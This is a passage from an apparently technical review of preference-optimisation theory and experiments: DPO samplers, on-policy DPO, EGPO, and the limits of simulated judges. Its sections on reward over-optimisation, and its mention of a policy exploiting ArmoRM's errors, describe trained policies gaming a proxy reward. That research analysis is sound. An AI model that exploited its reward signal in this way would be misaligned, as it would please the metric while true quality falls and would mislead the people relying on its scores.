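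*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* illustrates coverage collapse with the milder problem described earlier, in which the two best rewards are 1 and 0.8. Its figure plots the coverage coefficient alongside the reward and shows coverage getting worse while reward still rises. A reward plateau alone could have other causes, such as a learning rate that is too small. The run uses exact gradients, so there is no randomness and one run is enough.

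A single run on a chosen problem shows only that the effect is possible. Estimating how common it is would require running the simulation on many sets of rewards and starting probabilities, ideally ones measured in language models, and counting the runs that stall. The comparison with reference resets is also limited because it uses only one reset interval, and either method might do better with other settings.

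### A clear separation that fades

The work on DPO samplers by Shi and colleagues is the best case to examine because they test the same idea in a bandit and in language models. They prove quadratic convergence for the mixed samplers and only linear convergence for uniform sampling.

In the bandit simulation with exact gradients, the mixed samplers clearly converge faster than uniform sampling. Their error falls to machine precision so quickly that few points are left for judging the shape of the curve. The proved bounds guarantee an error of $10^{-16}$ within 7 steps for DPO-Mix-P and within 70 for uniform sampling. A good check for quadratic convergence is whether the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step.

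In the simulation with noisy gradients, the error stops falling at a higher level than with exact gradients, but the mixed samplers still do better. The theory does not settle whether they have this advantage when gradients are noisy.

Shi and colleagues have to change the sampler for language models. They draw some pairs from the current policy $\pi_\theta$. In the other pairs, they draw one response from a distribution proportional to $\pi_\theta^{3/2}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-1/2}$, which exaggerates what training has changed so far, and the second from a distribution proportional to $\pi_\theta^{1/2}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1/2}$, which partly undoes it. They approximate these distributions by mixing the logits of $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ at every token. They derive the equivalence for this step only under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and not under random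 sampling.

They train for three iterations on two datasets, Safe-RLHF and Iterative-Prompt. The same reward model scores both responses in each pair and later computes the win rate against the reference model. The table gives test win rates in percent, with the spread over three seeds in brackets.

| Method | Safe-RLHF, iteration 2 | Safe-RLHF, iteration 3 | Iterative-Prompt, iteration 2 | Iterative-Prompt, iteration 3 |
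|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla DPO (both responses from the reference) | 70.4 (0.9) | 73.3 (0.5) | 71.2 (0.9) | 79.0 (0.9) |
| On-policy DPO (both from the current policy) | 71.0 (0.3) | 78.3 (0.2) | 77.5 (0.4) | 83.5 (0.9) |
| Hybrid GSHF (one from each) | 70.2 (0.4) | 78.7 (0.2) | 80.3 (0.7) | 82.1 (1.3) |
| Mixed sampler | 71.9 (0.7) | 80.7 (0.8) | 77.7 (0.4) | 84.4 (1.7) |

On Safe-RLHF, the mixed sampler finishes 2.4 points ahead of on-policy DPO. If the spreads are standard deviations, the 95 percent confidence interval for this lead runs from about 0.5 to 4.3 points. On Iterative-Prompt, the lead is 0.9 points, with an interval from about −2.6 to 4.4, which is too wide to establish which method is better. Reliably detecting a true difference of 0.9 points would take around 36 seeds per method. The seeds also differ only after the first iteration, so the spreads exclude any variation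 from that iteration.

Even the solid result on Safe-RLHF is not evidence about convergence rates. In the theory, all samplers lead to the same optimum $\pi^*$, so a faster sampler should be ahead early and lose its lead as the others catch up. On Safe-RLHF, however, the lead over on-policy DPO grows from 0.9 to 2.4 points, and on Iterative-Prompt the mixed sampler trails Hybrid GSHF after two iterations. All the methods may still be far from $\pi^*$, but nobody measured that distance.

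The other rows of the table fit the theory no better. Shi and colleagues classify both vanilla and on-policy DPO as uniform sampling, so their theorem gives both the same rate. Yet the two differ by 5.0 points on Safe-RLHF and 4.5 on Iterative-Prompt, a larger gap than the one between on-policy DPO and the mixed sampler. Hybrid GSHF, which corresponds to one component of the mixed sampler, beats on-policy DPO on one dataset and loses to it on the other. The experiment therefore supports on-policy sampling fairly well, and the mixed sampler on one dataset, but it does not show that quadratic convergence is the reason for the improvement.

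Shi and colleagues acknowledge part of this limitation. They describe the reward model as a way to simulate a true Bradley-Terry judge under controlled conditions, and they say that reward-model scores are not enough to evaluate a method.

### Fresh pairs against old pairs

Kim and colleagues test their claim that on-policy DPO improves its own data. In their first experiment, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters learns to summarise Reddit posts. A larger Pythia reward model labels the training pairs, and gpt-5-mini judges the summaries. On-policy DPO draws new pairs in each of five iterations, while off-policy DPO makes five passes over the pairs from the first iteration.

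Over five runs, on-policy DPO clearly improves in both win rate and reward, while off-policy DPO levels off early and gets worse after the first epoch. Using a separate judge makes this stronger evidence of real improvement than a win rate from the labelling model would be.

But the comparison changes both the sampling policy and the amount of data, because the on-policy version sees five times as many labelled pairs. The theorem concerns how many pairs each method needs, so a direct test would give the off-policy version five fresh batches from the reference policy. Shi and colleagues' setup is closer to such a test, since every method there generates its own pairs in each iteration.

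The second experiment fine-tunes Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general chat, with labels from the reward model ArmoRM. The judge is AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic benchmark that compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. These are the win rates after correction for answer length, in percent:

| Method | Start | Iteration 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy DPO | 31.97 | 39.83 | 43.16 | 45.44 | – | – |
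| REBEL | 31.97 | 40.84 | 43.02 | 43.81 | 43.63 | 42.90 |
| REBEL with reward calibration | 31.97 | 39.02 | 42.16 | 42.67 | 43.90 | 44.07 |

Off-policy DPO reaches 41.26 after three epochs, so on-policy training again comes out ahead. Scores on general benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning hardly change.

Under the theorem, the distance to $\pi^*$ shrinks by a constant factor per round. If win rates followed the same pattern, each gain would be a fixed fraction of the one before. The actual fractions are 0.42 and 0.68 for on-policy DPO, and 0.45, 0.16, 2.4 and 0.14 for the calibrated version of REBEL. These results don't confirm exponential convergence, but they don't refute the theorem either, because a win rate is not a distance to $\pi^*$.

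REBEL resets its reference policy every round, and Kim and colleagues predicted that it would eventually degenerate. Calibration is meant to prevent this by subtracting part of the reward that the policy has already absorbed. Kim and colleagues read REBEL's decline after the third iteration as confirmation of their prediction, but the decline is only 0.9 points and the table gives no measure of spread. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a single win rate near 44 percent has a sampling error of up to about 1.7 points, though comparing checkpoints on the same prompts cancels some of it. A policy that exploits errors in ArmoRM would also produce such a decline. Measuring how varied the answers are and how ArmoRM scores them would help to tell these explanations apart.

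### Judges with cyclic preferences

Zhou and colleagues designed EGPO for preferences that no reward function can represent. Their tabular simulations use ten responses, and the probability that one beats another is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn independently for each pair. On average, 30 of the 120 triples form a cycle, while the Bradley-Terry model would produce none. The simulations are therefore a suitable test of the algorithm, but they don't resemble any measured population of raters.

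With exact updates, EGPO is consistently among the fastest methods, and its lead is largest at the weakest penalty, $\beta=0.001$, which agrees with the theory. All methods use the same learning rate for a given $\beta$. This keeps the comparison simple, but each method might do better with its own rate. Zhou and colleagues also test a small neural network on 100 responses, and versions of the methods that estimate each update from 100 samples.

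Their language-model experiment uses three copies of the small model Gemma-2-2B. They train one on public preference data as the judge and another as the reference policy, and start each training run from the reference policy. They sample from the current policy at a high temperature, restricted to the ten most probable tokens at each position, whereas their theory uses uniform sampling.

Each algorithm runs for ten epochs. The judge picks the two best checkpoints of each algorithm by win rate against the reference, then compares these checkpoints with each other. EGPO's two checkpoints win 76.9 and 77.4 percent of comparisons with the reference, and between 50.6 and 53.1 percent against the closest rival, magnetic preference optimisation (MPO). Without repeated runs, it's hard to know how meaningful the lead over MPO is.

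Zhou and colleagues also see evidence of non-transitive preferences in these results, because MPO does slightly worse against the reference than Nash-MD does, but beats Nash-MD directly. However, MPO beats both and Nash-MD beats the reference, so there is no cycle. The same pattern can occur when every rater agrees on a single reward. Suppose the reference always earns 0.5 and Nash-MD always earns 0.6, while MPO earns 0.7 in 70 percent of cases and 0.4 otherwise. If raters always prefer the response with the higher reward, Nash-MD beats the reference every time, while MPO beats both the reference and Nash-MD 70 percent of the time.

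### What a simulated judge leaves out

A reward model always gives the same response the same score. Shi and colleagues train on the preference probability implied by the scores, which also removes the randomness of sampling a winner. Human preference labels are noisier because raters disagree with each other, get tired and sometimes choose without reading the responses.

Raters who choose at random add noise, and they can also make it impossible for a single Bradley-Terry reward function to fit the whole group's preferences. Suppose half the raters are careful and follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for responses A, B and C, while the other half choose at random. Then 69 percent of all raters prefer A to B, and 69 percent prefer B to C. A single reward function that fits these two figures implies that 83 percent prefer A to C, but the true figure is 74 percent.

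The sampler then affects where training ends up as well as how fast it gets there. DPO fits a reward difference of 1.60 between A and C if the pairs contain only A with B and B with C, but 1.05 if they contain only A with C. At $\beta=0.1$, this changes the odds of A against C by a factor of about 250. The theorems that compare samplers assume that all the samplers share one target, and so does an experiment with a perfect Bradley-Terry judge.

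Errors in the reward model are a separate problem. Kim and colleagues note that on-policy DPO converges to the preferences of whoever supplies the labels. For methods that train directly on a reward model's score differences, they prove a bound equal to the largest of three terms. The first shrinks as the batches grow, the second shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and the third is the reward model's error, which more training does not remove.

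### When more optimisation makes things worse

Training also shifts probability towards responses that the reward model overrates, a process called reward over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this by using one reward model in place of human raters to label data for smaller reward models. The policy was then trained against one of the smaller models, while the original model provided the true score.

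The true score first rose and then fell, even as the score used for training kept improving. For best-of-$N$ sampling, a simple curve fitted the change in true score:

$$d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and is gone at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with a logarithm in place of the second $d$. A 2024 follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern in DPO and related methods, often before the first pass through the data was complete. Razin and colleagues' more recent RLOO experiments, described earlier, fit this pattern.

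A method that converges faster on the reward model's score is not necessarily better, because it also reaches the peak in true quality sooner, and after the same number of steps its true quality may already be falling. An experiment in which one model both labels and judges cannot detect this, because the judge has the same errors as the labels. With a separate judge, a fall in the judge's score while the training score rises suggests over-optimisation, whereas a fall in both scores has some other cause.

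### Testing coverage collapse in a language model

Coverage collapse leads to a prediction that an experiment on a language model could disprove. A suitable experiment would use programming tasks and score solutions automatically, so that there is no reward model to exploit. A program could give 1 to solutions that pass every test, 0.8 to those that fail only the hardest test, and 0 to all others.

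Suppose that on some task the base model produces full solutions 5 percent of the time, near misses 35 percent and failures 60 percent. If each of the three groups behaves like one response in a bandit, the formula from the discussion of stalling gives

$$0.2\times0.35\times0.70-0.60\times0.30\approx-0.13.$$

The negative sign means that the odds of a full solution over a near miss should fall at first. A second copy of the model would train on the same task with near misses scored 0. For that copy, the bandit model predicts that these odds will rise from the start. If the odds move the same way in both copies, the bandit model is wrong about this task.

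The experiment would also show how failures behave, which the theory has to assume. If all failures rise and fall together, the probability of a full solution should increase from the first step, though more slowly than that of near misses, and the result would be a harmless delay. If failures split into five or more equal, independent groups, the probability of a full solution should fall at first, which would be the start of a collapse.

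The first runs should train a separate copy for each task, so that tasks cannot interfere, and should use large groups of responses to keep sampling noise low. With 2,000 fresh answers, a probability of 5 percent can be measured to within about half a percentage point. Later runs could train on all tasks together and compare a fixed reference policy with periodic resets, using the same number of samples and a separately tuned penalty for each. Training with a learned reward model instead of the program, but still using the program to evaluate the results, would then show how much over-optimisation adds.
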